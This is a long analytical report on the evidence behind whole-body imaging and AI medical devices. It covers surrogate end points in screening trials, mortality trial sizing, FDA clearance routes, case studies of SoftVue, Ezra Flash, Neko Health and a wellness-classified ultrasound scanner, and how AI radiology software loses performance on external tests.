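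*Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* used English cancer records to model a trial with three yearly tests. It estimated 6 to 23% fewer late-stage cancers over three years, but 6 to 9% fewer cancer deaths over five years. If the model is right, even a trial that met a target of 20% fewer late-stage cancers might prevent less than 10% of cancer deaths.

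A Swedish trial of AI in mammography used a better substitute as its main outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next was due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their X-rays read either in the usual way, by two radiologists, or with AI support. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each image and helped them find suspicious areas.

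| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed narrowly. This established only that AI was not much worse on this measure, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as a reduction in later diagnoses. The evidence that AI improved sensitivity is stronger, and false alarms did not increase.

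Interval cancers could be used instead of deaths to judge AI-assisted mammography because earlier trials had already shown that mammography saves lives. The remaining question was whether women would lose some of that benefit if AI took over part of the reading. An interval cancer is one that screening failed to catch in time, so a large rise would have been a warning. Overdiagnosis is also unlikely to make the results look better, because finding more harmless tumors doesn't prevent interval cancers.

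The Swedish method can't be used for whole-body scans yet, because no trial has shown that these scans save lives. If one did, a company could use the method to compare an AI reader or a cheaper scanner with the proven scan. That comparison would take a few years and cost less than the first trial.

### How large a mortality trial would be

Suppose that 2.0% of people without scans would die of cancer during the trial, and that scans would cut this to 1.8%, a relative fall of 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of people needed in each group is:

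n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.020 and p₂ = 0.018, this gives 7.84 × 0.0373 ÷ 0.000004, or about 73,000 people per group and 146,000 in all. The trial would need to be about the size of NHS-Galleri but last much longer. Otis Brawley, an oncologist at Johns Hopkins University, gave MedCity News a similar estimate of 50,000 to 150,000 people followed for 10 to 30 years.

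Real trials need more people. If a fifth of those invited didn't turn up, the reduction would shrink from 10% to 8%, and each group would need about 115,000 people. Counting deaths from every cause would include any caused by follow-up surgery. But if 8% of participants died during the trial, detecting the same fall of 0.2 percentage points would take about 285,000 people per group.

Davenport argues that the companies have little reason to pay for a trial. If it succeeded, insurers would have to cover the scan and its price would collapse, and if it failed, the product would no longer be viable. Ateev Mehrotra, a researcher at Brown University, wants public funding instead. Midjourney might find a trial easier than the MRI companies would. Ten machines working 12 hours a day could scan 73,000 people in about seven months, even at the prototype's 20 minutes each. A company that expects more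 customers than it can serve could also allocate early places by lottery and, with consent, follow everyone who entered through cancer and death registries. Midjourney would first need a scan that doctors could use to look for disease.

### Worry, surgery and longer waits

Hercules has produced some evidence on worry. Prenuvo surveyed participants 14 months after their scans, and 92.3% reported no anxiety about a finding that later proved harmless, according to Imaging Technology News' *Whole-Body MRI Study Participants Say Benefits Outweigh Worry* (2026). Of the 17 people who did report such anxiety, 13 still thought the scan was worth it. About 93% of participants called the scan highly valuable and said they would do it again.

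The percentages imply only about 221 respondents. About 17 of them, or 7.7%, worried, but that is a share of everyone surveyed, and most of them probably never had a false alarm. If 30% had an uncertain finding, as in some of the studies above, the 17 would be about a quarter of those 66 people. If only 5% needed follow-up, as in Prenuvo's earlier data, that would be 11 people, fewer than the 17 who worried. The question also leaves out people whose findings were still unexplained. People who chose to have a scan may judge it kindly, and after 14 months they may have forgotten a few weeks of worry.

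Still, the survey is evidence that most customers don't regret their scans. Prenuvo's *Whole-Body MRI Screening and Anxiety* argues that the important question is whether worry lasts, and Patel and colleagues cite a German cohort study to support their view that evidence of psychological harm is limited. Davenport is more concerned about the minority whose findings stay uncertain for years and who may begin to see themselves as patients. A survey of average experience could easily miss them.

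A scan can also burden other people. When doctors look into an unclear finding, an insurer often pays, and the appointments take up time that sicker patients need. According to epocrates, Mann and colleagues found modest delays in cancer diagnosis in the English regions that took part in the Galleri trial. A private service that scanned far more people could cause longer delays.

### Can people ignore what doesn't matter?

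A strict threshold would prevent much of this harm if people kept to it. Alexander, a psychiatrist, doubts they would. A patient who learns of a large mass in the brain will want it investigated, and a doctor who declines will imagine explaining that decision in court. Alexander also compares internal organs to skin, where new pimples and warts appear all the time, so even monthly images would keep showing new bumps, most of them harmless.

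The British trial ProtecT randomly assigned 1,643 men with prostate cancers found through screening to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. After 15 years about 3% had died of prostate cancer, with no significant difference between the groups, so monitoring was a safe choice for most. But by then 61% of the men in the monitoring group had had surgery or radiotherapy. Some needed it because the cancer had progressed, but many probably found it hard to leave a known cancer untreated. The NELSON lung-screening trial had more success because radiologists gave everyone with an uncertain nodule the same plan, with a date for the next scan and a growth rate that would trigger a referral. A whole-body service would need rules like that for every organ, and evidence that they are safe.

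### Adding up the gains and losses

In Astral Codex Ten's *Should People Avoid Whole-Body Screening Info?*, Alexander estimated that for every 1,000 people who have a whole-body MRI, 300 would need follow-up, 20 would have a prompt biopsy and 8 would live longer or better. Those 8 would gain an average of four quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. After subtracting about 7 QALYs for anxiety, side effects and lost time, he estimated a net gain of 25 QALYs for $2.7 million. That is $108,000 per QALY, slightly above the $100,000 that health economists often consider good value.

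Alexander described the inputs as order-of-magnitude guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them. If 4 people benefited instead of 8, the net gain would be 9 QALYs at $300,000 each. No trial has measured how many people benefit from whole-body MRI. By the same estimates, the tradeoff is better for a rich person who doesn't care about the price, with a gain of about 210 hours of healthy life for 6 hours of appointments. Alexander suspects that fewer people are immune to anxiety and bad medical advice than think they are.

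A cheaper scanner would not make screening much more cost-effective if it also found fewer cancers. Alexander guesses that ultrasound would find about half as many as MRI. If a scan cost $200 instead of $2,000 but led to the same follow-up, 1,000 scans and their follow-up would cost $900,000 and yield 9 QALYs. That is $100,000 per QALY, almost the same as for MRI.

Midjourney said in its launch announcement that it was "completely possible" that enough early imaging could avoid 30% of all deaths and 50% of healthcare costs. The announcement gives no source or calculation for these figures and does not define "enough". Geiger looked for evidence behind the claim in *Everyone Has Something* and found none.

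Since everyone dies eventually, the 30% claim about deaths makes sense only as deaths postponed. Cancer causes about 17% of deaths worldwide, so preventing every cancer death would not reach 30%. Heart disease and stroke cause about one in three deaths. If imaging halved cancer deaths, it would also have to prevent about two-thirds of deaths from heart disease and stroke to reach 30%. If scans cut deaths from every cancer by 20%, as lung CT does for lung cancer, they would avoid about 3% of all deaths. The Danish trial's best estimate was 5%. Future treatments may raise these figures, and scans may persuade some people to exercise, but nobody has shown an effect near 30%.

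The claim about costs is even weaker. Cancer care accounts for roughly 5% of American health spending, so imaging would have to prevent a great deal of other illness to halve the total. Alexander's estimate includes no savings on treatment, and Levin-Scherz expects employers who offer Galleri to spend more on healthcare. Midjourney could make both claims testable by publishing the diseases it has in mind, the deaths and costs each causes, and the share it expects imaging to prevent.

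## What regulatory clearance shows and what it leaves open

Companies can sell whole-body scans without running a trial that measures deaths. Under American law, the evidence a maker needs depends on what it says its device is for.

### Intended use

A device's intended use depends on the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labeling, under the federal rule in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, and small print does not settle the question. An older wording of the rule, in LegalFix's *Meaning of intended uses*, lists advertisements and oral statements by a company's representatives as possible evidence of intent, so a founder's remarks at a launch event may count. In 2021 the FDA amended the rule so that a device does not gain a new intended use merely because its maker knows that doctors use it in other ways.

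That amendment matters for whole-body MRI because manufacturers obtain clearance for MRI machines as a source of images that help doctors make a diagnosis, and doctors may then scan anyone they like. FDA's *Full-Body CT Scans* describes the same division for CT. The agency forbids manufacturers to promote CT for whole-body screening of people without symptoms, and knows of no scientific evidence that such scans do more good than harm. But it does not regulate practitioners, who may use a device for any purpose they think appropriate. In 2004 the FDA complained that CT clinics implying it had approved CT for screening "misrepresent the actual situation". A clinic's claim to use an FDA-cleared MRI machine can be true even though nobody has had to show that scanning healthy people on it helps them.

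### The American routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Bandages are in Class I, most imaging machines in Class II, and many implants in Class III. What a company has to show depends on the device's class, its intended use and whether similar products exist.

| Route | What the company must show | Accuracy in patients? | Better health for patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
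| General wellness policy | Nothing in advance, if the product is low-risk and makes only wellness claims | Only if it displays values that resemble clinical ones | No |
| Exempt device | Nothing in advance, if the device belongs to an exempt type | No | No |
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | Sometimes | Rarely |
| De Novo | The benefits of a new type of low- or moderate-risk device outweigh its risks | Usually, if it detects disease | Usually inferred from accuracy |
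| Premarket approval | Scientific evidence gives reasonable assurance that a high-risk device is safe and effective | Yes, if it detects disease | Usually inferred from accuracy |

The FDA last revised its wellness policy on January 6, 2026, replacing a 2019 version. To qualify under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product must have only wellness uses, such as managing weight or improving fitness. It must not pierce the skin or use technology that needs specific controls to be safe, such as lasers. The maker may mention a disease only to say that a healthy lifestyle may reduce its risk or help people live with it. The FDA does not check whether such products work, and it warns that inclusion under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

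The main change in January lets a wearable that estimates blood pressure through the skin qualify as a general wellness product, provided that its maker has validated the readings and offers them only for wellness. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* traces this change to a dispute with WHOOP. The FDA warned the company in 2025 that a blood-pressure feature made its wrist strap an unauthorized medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* concludes that the revision somewhat expands the range of products that may qualify.

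The revision also lists claims that disqualify a product from the wellness category, including clinical accuracy and equivalence to an FDA-authorized device. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that a statute excludes wellness software from the definition of a device, but wellness hardware depends on the FDA's choice not to enforce its rules. The FDA could reverse that choice without new legislation, so hardware makers have less legal security than software makers.

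To get 510(k) clearance, a company compares its device with a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The predicate may have been cleared the same way, so a chain of comparisons can stretch back to devices sold before May 28, 1976. Laboratory tests are often enough for clearance.

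De Novo is for devices that have no predicate. In 2018 the FDA used it to authorize IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. The maker had tested it on 900 people with diabetes in 10 primary-care clinics, where it had a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 90%. This is much stronger evidence than most 510(k) files contain, but it does not show whether using the software helps patients keep their sight.

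### Midjourney's letter from the FDA

Calloway, Midjourney's head of medical, told Hart that the company was "strictly bounding the system to general wellness" and had confirmed this classification with the FDA. According to the more exact account in Midjourney's *On Medical Device Development*, the company sent the FDA a 513(g) request in February 2026, asking how the agency would classify the scanner. The FDA replied on June 4 that the scanner is a Class II medical device but needs no 510(k), because it measures body composition and is not meant for diagnosis or treatment.

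This exemption is a different route from the general wellness policy, under which the FDA does not enforce its registration, labeling and injury-reporting rules. Midjourney lists all three among its remaining duties, so customers get slightly more protection than the word "wellness" suggests. They get no more assurance about accuracy, because under either route the company can open its spa without showing the FDA that its measurements are right.

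The regulatory category fits Midjourney's product loosely. Innolitics' *MNW · Analyzer, Body Composition* reproduces the regulation, which describes a device that estimates blood flow in the arms and legs from changes in electrical resistance and extends the exemption to body-composition analyzers. Midjourney's product code, OMV, covers ultrasound analyzers, which the FDA describes as hand-held devices that a user places on the skin. A hand-held fat meter cannot show customers an image of their liver. The company described its product to the FDA before getting this answer, so the agency also judged that the product fit the category.

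Midjourney accepts that the letter "isn't a stamp of approval" and that claims beyond body composition could end the exemption. Its launch puts the exemption at some risk because the company compared the scanner with MRI and discussed avoiding 30% of deaths. Midjourney now describes such capabilities as future goals that would need FDA submissions. This is a reasonable defense while nobody can buy a scan, but it will be weaker if the company uses similar language when selling scans.

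The June images came from a study titled "Collection of Body Composition Images for Midjourney Scanner Product Announcement", which was meant to demonstrate the device publicly. An independent ethics board approved the study. The board's job was to protect the volunteers, so its approval is not evidence of accuracy. The study had a weight limit, which may have excluded some of the people who are hardest to image with ultrasound.

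Midjourney plans to complete "verification and validation" by August 2027, three months before the spa opens. In engineering, this means checking that a machine meets its specification and its users' needs. These checks would provide evidence of accuracy only if the specification included agreement with an established measurement, such as DXA or MRI. The company could publish the results of that comparison before the spa opens.

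By contrast, Stempniak reports that Prenuvo obtained FDA clearance for its AI software that measures body composition. So two companies can sell measurements of muscle and fat after quite different amounts of review, probably because Prenuvo's product is software that processes medical images.

### Ezra Flash: clearance for less noise

Ezra Flash is a neural network that removes noise from MRI images. The FDA cleared it for head images in 2023 and extended the clearance on January 2, 2025, to certain images of the abdomen and pelvis. Its predicates were Ezra's own earlier version and SubtleMR, another noise-reduction program. The FDA (2025) clearance file describes three main tests:

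| Quantity | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio in selected regions | At least 5% better on average than in the original images |
| Contrast-to-noise ratio in selected regions | Any average improvement |
| Noise as people perceive it | At least half a point better on a rating scale |

These tests suit a claim to reduce noise, but a crude blur might pass all of them. For example, software could replace each cell of an image with the average of a 2-by-2 block. If the noise in neighboring cells is independent, it falls by half, so both ratios double in any large, even region. But a lesion that fills only one cell loses three-quarters of its contrast, so its contrast-to-noise ratio falls by half and a radiologist is less likely to see it.

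Ezra's network is much more sophisticated than a blur, and the clinic keeps the original images, so a radiologist can check the enhanced images against them. But Ezra compared the enhanced images with their noisy originals, not with full-length scans of the same people. The file describes no test of whether readers found disease or whether the network had removed a real structure or added a false one.

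Reports of the clearance made it sound broader than it was. Medical Economics ran the headline *AI-powered MRI cancer-screening tool receives FDA clearance*. Stempniak quoted Ezra's founder, who called it an important step toward a 15-minute, $500 whole-body scan, and reported that about 6% of Ezra's customers had identified cancer. That is roughly four to five times the rate of confirmed cancer in the studies described earlier, but it may include suspected cancers or people who already had a diagnosis. The clearance is not evidence for or against the 6% figure, because the FDA reviewed a noise filter, not a screening service.

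### SoftVue: the same machine with a bigger claim

SoftVue, made by Delphinus Medical Technologies, is the approved device most similar to Midjourney's scanner. A woman lies face down with one breast in a tank of warm water while a ring of ultrasound sensors moves along the breast. Delphinus first obtained 510(k) clearance for SoftVue as an imaging device. According to Innolitics, the file for that clearance relied on tests with phantoms and contained no mention of a study of radiologists.

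Delphinus then wanted to claim that SoftVue, read by a radiologist together with a mammogram, helps find cancer in women with dense breasts and no symptoms. The new claim made SoftVue a Class III device that needed premarket approval, although it worked on the same principles as before. The FDA's summary of the evidence appears in Innolitics' *SoftVue™ Automated Whole Breast Ultrasound System with Sequr™ Breast Interface Assembly*.

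For the main study, Delphinus selected an enriched sample of scans from a registry of women having routine screening, 36 with cancer and 104 without. A biopsy had confirmed each cancer within 15 months of the scan, and the other women had a clear follow-up or a benign biopsy. Each of 32 radiologists read a woman's mammogram and locked in an answer, then looked at her SoftVue images and answered again.

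The main measure was the AUC, which gave credit for a cancer only if the radiologist marked the correct breast. A supporting analysis required the radiologist to mark the correct spot. The table also applies this stricter rule to sensitivity.

| | Mammogram alone | With SoftVue | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, correct breast (main measure) | 0.642 | 0.690 | +0.048 (−0.003 to +0.098) |
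| AUC, correct spot | 0.544 | 0.598 | +0.055 (+0.006 to +0.103) |
| Sensitivity, correct spot | 29.8% | 37.2% | +7.4 points (+0.7 to +14.1) |
| Specificity | 87.6% | 82.4% | −5.3 points (−8.8 to −1.7) |

SoftVue narrowly missed its main goal, since the first interval includes zero. The FDA still approved it in October 2021, largely on the supporting analysis, which it considered more relevant to the intended use. That is defensible because a doctor needs to know where a cancer is, but giving more weight to a second measure after the first has failed makes a lucky result more likely. SoftVue probably helps a little, but the evidence is weaker than "FDA-approved" implies.

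In a news release published by Applied Radiology as *3D Whole Breast Ultrasound Tomography System Receives FDA Approval* (2021), Delphinus promised up to 20% more cancers detected and "potentially fewer biopsies". The first claim fits the data, because detection rose from 29.8% to 37.2%, a relative gain of 25%. The second is harder to support, because these figures count a scan as positive if it looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, and false alarms rose by that measure.

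If 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, the study's figures imply about 52 extra false alarms and less than one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. Both numbers would be smaller in ordinary practice, where radiologists recommend far fewer biopsies than those in the study did. But false alarms fell when the researchers also counted milder findings, which usually lead to a repeat scan six months later.

The approval file also helps to judge Midjourney's promise of half-millimeter detail. SoftVue images a single breast, with no gas or bone in the way, at 3 MHz. Delphinus specifies a resolution better than 1 millimeter for its sharpest type of image and better than 15 millimeters for its sound-speed map. Midjourney's hardware is newer and has far more sensors, but it has to image a whole torso.

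None of this evidence concerns deaths. Even the FDA's most demanding route allowed Delphinus to claim better cancer detection on the basis of 140 women's scans. Delphinus did have to measure and publish sensitivity and specificity, and accept a narrow label for SoftVue as a supplement to mammography, not a replacement.

### Neko Health: cleared parts and an untested whole

Neko Health, a Swedish company founded by Hjalmar Nilsonne and Spotify's Daniel Ek, opened its first American clinic in New York on September 24, 2026. A one-hour visit costs $499, and Neko Health (2026) reported a waiting list of more than 25,000 people. Neko photographs the skin, measures circulation and takes blood tests, but does not image the internal organs. A clinician then discusses the results.

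The FDA cleared two of Neko's devices in May 2026. One of them, Derma-2, takes color photographs and thermal images of the skin. The clearance covers the thermal imaging, since the photography is exempt (FDA, 2026). The thermal images are meant to be used alongside other methods, and a professional decides what they mean. Neko ran bench tests on the cameras but no clinical studies.

Spectrum-2 uses patterns of light to measure oxygen in the blood near the skin's surface. The FDA (2026) file describes bench tests and two retrospective clinical studies. In the first study, the device detected the fall in oxygen when researchers cut off blood flow and the rise when they restored it, and its readings agreed well with those of a research instrument. The second, which used data from earlier Neko devices, found that the method worked across skin tones, ages and sexes. This is good evidence that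 Spectrum-2 measures what it should. But the FDA cleared it for people with "potential circulatory compromise", and a typical customer who feels well is not obviously in that group.

Neko also measures heartbeats with Echo, a device that uses lasers. *Neko Health AB*, a database entry, lists only the two May clearances, and neither is for Echo-2. The entry may be out of date, and it covers only 510(k) clearances. Move the Needle's *Body scans* (2026) describes a study of 238 people in which Echo's timing of one phase of the heartbeat agreed with standard ultrasound to within 25 milliseconds. Most of that study's authors worked for Neko.

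The FDA's rule for CT assumes that one company makes the machine and another uses it. Neko makes its devices, uses them only in its own clinics, and advertises the visit to healthy people. It is unclear whether the rule's ban on promotion or the freedom it gives practitioners should apply to Neko.

Nobody has had to show that the whole visit helps, and the evidence that it does is limited. Neko reported that 1% of 2,707 people scanned in Stockholm in 2023, about 27, received potentially life-saving treatment. It also reported that markers of heart and metabolic health had improved in 9,138 people who returned for a second scan. Neko acknowledges that without a randomized comparison group these figures cannot show that its scans caused the improvements. People who return may be the ones who changed their habits, and unusually bad readings tend to improve by the next test anyway.

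Move the Needle also cites a 2019 Cochrane review of trials of general health checks. Its analysis of deaths from any cause covered 11 trials with 233,298 people and found that the checks had little or no effect. None of those trials tested Neko's technology, but Neko's blood pressure and cholesterol checks resemble the checks they tested.

### When the software changes after clearance

AI software changes often, and clearance applies to a particular version. A company must submit a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, it tests the new version, documents its decision not to submit a new 510(k), and keeps the record for inspectors.

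Since 2022 the law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan. In its original submission, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what result it will require before release. If the FDA agrees, the company can make those changes without a new submission. For example, a plan might let the company retrain a network on images from a new brand of scanner, as long as the network's sensitivity on a fixed test set did not fall. The FDA database lists no such plan for Ezra Flash, so a major update would need another submission, as the extension to the abdomen and pelvis did.

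A small change to a scanner can spoil its images, as happened during SoftVue's registry study. Delphinus changed a software setting to let technologists use gentler suction, because some women had found the suction uncomfortable. The breast then did not extend far enough into the water. The company noticed the problem only when the results of its first main reader study did not match those of its pilot. It had to discard the scans of 32 women, including 14 of the 50 with cancer, and repeat the study with new radiologists. The FDA would not review a comparable change in advance for a 510(k)-exempt device such as Midjourney's scanner, so customers would depend on the company to notice any resulting problem.

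### What surveys of AI devices have found

By mid-2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. Daniel Windecker and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of 903 of them in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025. Companies reported a clinical performance study for 56% of these devices and stated that they had not done one for 24%. For the rest, it was unclear from the summaries whether a study had been done. Few of the reported studies were randomized trials, and fewer than a third gave results separately for men and women. Some companies may have submitted data to the FDA that the public summaries leave out, so these figures are better evidence of what outsiders can check than of what testing companies did.

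Another 2025 study, by Lee and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and most affected products with no reported clinical validation. This suggests that testing in patients before sale would catch some faults earlier, although the study cannot prove it. Many recalls are software corrections, and companies with more users are more likely to discover a fault.

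### Europe, Britain and the rules on advertising

The European Union requires a clinical evaluation for every medical device, and independent companies called notified bodies check all but the lowest-risk devices. Software that informs a diagnosis almost always needs this check. Companies can still rely on studies of an equivalent device, and they do not have to show that patients live longer. The EU's definition of a medical device includes products for investigating anatomy, so Midjourney could find it harder there than in the United States to argue that a scanner sold for body composition is a lifestyle product exempt from these rules.

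Britain accepts devices certified under either European rules or its own. Its own rules derive from older EU directives, which let makers certify some diagnostic software themselves. The British regulator has planned to move such software into classes that need an outside check.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also requires advertisers to have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for a health claim before they make it, even if the FDA never reviews the product. Under the FTC's 2022 guidance, claims of a health benefit generally need randomized trials. The requirement also covers implied claims, and a disclaimer does not excuse an advertisement that misleads overall. By this standard, a spa could rely on a modest comparison with MRI to advertise a measurement of thigh muscle, but it would need far more evidence to suggest that its customers will live longer.

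Enforcement comes after companies have made their claims, and the penalties can be small. In 2015 the FTC acted against the marketers of two phone apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, alleging that they lacked adequate evidence for their claims that the apps could judge melanoma risk from a photograph. MelApp's maker settled for about $18,000.

### Is the wellness route a good idea?

The case for starting with wellness is that the first product carries little risk and can pay for research on the next. Ultrasound uses no ionizing radiation, and a one-kilogram error in a body-fat measurement does little harm. If every new imaging machine needed a large accuracy study before its first sale, only large companies could afford to build one. Midjourney expects its first scanner to bring feedback from hundreds of thousands of people, and time and data for the harder claims. It also asked the FDA for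 a classification early and has published its reasoning and a schedule that outsiders can hold it to.

Critics object that customers are buying hope as well as a measurement. Davenport told Hart that racing to market with claims that will almost certainly prove untrue is "ethically problematic". Hart argued that the wellness label lets Midjourney hint at MRI-quality images and longer lives without having to prove either. The promised data may also be less useful than they sound unless the company can link the scans to customers' later medical records. Midjourney says that HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, will generally not cover its first product, but that it is building its systems to that standard.

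Both sides have a point, and how Midjourney describes the scan to customers will probably matter more than its legal category. The company could sell body composition measurements honestly by publishing the scan's accuracy before the spa opens, keeping claims about cancer and longer life out of its marketing, and telling every customer that the scan did not look for disease.

It is harder to decide what to tell customers when a scan shows a possible disease. The FDA's wellness policy lets a product suggest seeing a professional about an unusual reading, as long as it doesn't name a disease or describe the reading as abnormal. That works for a heart rate but is much less suitable for a picture of a 5-centimeter lump in the kidney. The customer could die if the company said nothing, but saying what the lump might be would turn the scan into a diagnosis. Midjourney could hide the picture and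 show only totals for muscle and fat, but the picture is most of what it is advertising. Calloway told Hart that the company was being "highly intentional" about the scanner's interface but gave no specifics.

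## Independent replication

Regulators mostly judge a product by tests that its maker designed and ran. Outsiders can check the results by re-analyzing the company's data, testing the finished product on new patients, or repeating the whole study. These checks support different claims, though people often call any of them "independent validation".

### Re-analysis, external validation and a full repeat

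In a re-analysis, outsiders redo the calculations on the original data. They can catch arithmetic mistakes, exclusions that favor the result, and missing counts. For example, someone with Polaris's records could quickly find out how many people the scan flagged. A re-analysis can test whether the published figures follow from the data, but it can't correct the data. If a missed cancer never reached the company's records, it will be missing from every re-analysis.

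External validation tests a fixed system on patients, sites or machines that played no part in its development. Internal validation uses a held-back part of the development data. Its weakness, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, is that the hospital, time period and kinds of patients stay the same. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* ranks prospective validation, on patients who arrive after the software is finished, as the strongest evidence that a system is useful in clinics. External validation supports the claim that a result carries over to patients like those in the new test. A company can validate its own product externally, so external validation is not necessarily independent.

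In a full repeat, people with no stake in the result recruit new participants, operate the machine, read the scans and find out who was ill. This is the only check that tests whether the result depended on the company's choices and the skill of its staff. A successful repeat supports the claim that customers elsewhere would get the advertised result.

Suppose a company reports that its scan found 90 of 100 cancers, a sensitivity of 90%. A re-analysis shows that the company left out eight people with cancer whose scans were unreadable, so the sensitivity is 90 out of 108, or 83%. A hospital then runs the same software on its own patients, who are heavier, and gets 75%. Finally, an outside team scans new volunteers with its own technicians and follows them through a cancer registry, which reveals cancers that the company's follow-up phone calls would have missed. This team gets 62%. The estimate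 can fall this far even if the company's arithmetic was correct and nobody lied.

### Why performance falls elsewhere

Software learns the noise and contrast of the machines that produced its training images, so it can fail on scans from another brand of machine, as many networks did in the fastMRI contest. Patients also differ. Older people, for example, have more worn joints, scars and cysts that can look like disease.

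A program's probability estimates can become wrong when the disease is more or less common than it was where the program was developed, even if sensitivity and specificity hold. Suppose 20% of patients in the development group have cancer, and the program correctly gives a certain image a 50% chance of showing cancer. The image has raised the odds of cancer fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. Among apparently healthy customers, 2% of whom have cancer, the same image raises the odds from 1:49 to 4:49, a chance of about 8%, but the program will still report 50% unless someone adjusts it.

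A new software version can perform better or worse than the last one, so a test of version 2 is weak evidence about version 3. Readers often can't tell which version researchers tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers 36 products for eye images, found that only 27% of the studies reported the version.

Researchers have measured the fall in many kinds of medical AI:

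| Software | Measure | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network tested on older trauma patients | Specificity | 94% | 70% |
| Prostate MRI classifier | AUC | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Models predicting whether treatment has cleared an esophageal cancer, pooled | Sensitivity | 77% | 73% |
| Brain-scan model for Parkinson's disease | Accuracy | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| Model for melanoma of the eye | AUC | 0.864 | 0.931 |

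The first two rows come from *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*. The trauma network's sensitivity barely changed, from 85% to 86%, but among 1,000 patients without the condition, false alarms would rise from 60 to 300. A hospital that checked only whether the network caught the injuries would have missed this increase.

The esophageal figures, from *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, are less certain. The interval for the external result runs from 61% to 81%, so the four-point drop may be due to chance. In that review, external scores also tended to fall between 2019 and 2026, while internal scores rose slightly. Later teams may have fitted their own data more closely or chosen harder external tests.

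Some software does as well or better on new patients. The last row comes from *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, which suggests that the two groups of patients simply differed. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, most of the brain-scan models performed about as well on new patients, and performance fell most for software that analyzed speech or handwriting. One speech model's AUC dropped from 0.98 to 0.78.

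Large drops in performance on external tests are common but not inevitable. The orthopedic guide cites a review in which almost a quarter of externally tested deep-learning studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Published drops may understate the typical drop. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of its studies had an external test, and it warns that teams with stronger methods may be more likely to run one.

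### Testing rival products on the same patients

Companies test their products on different patients, so their advertised figures are hard to compare. Ahmed Maiter and colleagues at a hospital group in Sheffield, England, ran seven companies' lung cancer software on the same 5,235 chest X-rays, one per patient. Seventy-two of the patients had a confirmed cancer that was visible on the X-ray. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* gives the results, which the team published in *Radiology* in May 2026. The highest and lowest figures in the columns below don't all belong to the same product.

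| | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20.8% | 77.8% |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.5% | 28.4% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The most sensitive product found 56 of the 72 cancers and the least sensitive found 15. With 72 cancers, the margin of error on each sensitivity is about 10 percentage points, so chance can't explain that gap. The lowest predictive value was 1.5%, and 1.4% of all patients had a visible cancer, so a patient flagged by that product was hardly more likely to have one than a patient picked at random.

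The AUC varied much less than the sensitivity. Since the AUC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold a company sets, much of the difference in sensitivity between products probably comes from those thresholds. Hospitals might be able to fix that by adjusting the thresholds, if the makers allow it.

*Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of seven AI products for reading chest X-rays. Three found more cancers than the radiologists' original reports had, and four found fewer, though all seven had the CE mark required for sale in the European Union. The study used X-rays from one hospital and one X-ray system, and tested the software without a radiologist. The products might rank differently at another hospital, but a buyer can't safely treat them as interchangeable.

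Smaller comparisons have also found large differences between products. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two companies' software on the X-rays of 1,680 patients, using CT to check the results. One was better at catching fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, and the other was better at clearing people who didn't have them. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* compared two products with two radiologists on the CT scans of 102 patients. The radiologists found 90 to 94% of the nodules with about 2 to 4 false alarms per scan, and the software found 80 to 89% with about 5 to 8.

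*Comparison of commercial AI software performance* (2024) describes Project AIR, an earlier independent test of products that find lung nodules or estimate bone age from X-rays. Its researchers suggested that hospitals might one day refuse to buy from companies that won't take part in open comparisons. No such comparison seems to exist for whole-body scans, although a hospital could set one up by sending the same volunteers to Prenuvo, Ezra and SimonMed within a month.

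### How much published evidence comes from outsiders

Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for peer-reviewed papers on 173 AI products with a CE mark. By March 2023, 66% of the products had at least one paper, up from 36% of the 100 products in a 2020 survey. Among the 85 products in both surveys, the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81% as they aged.

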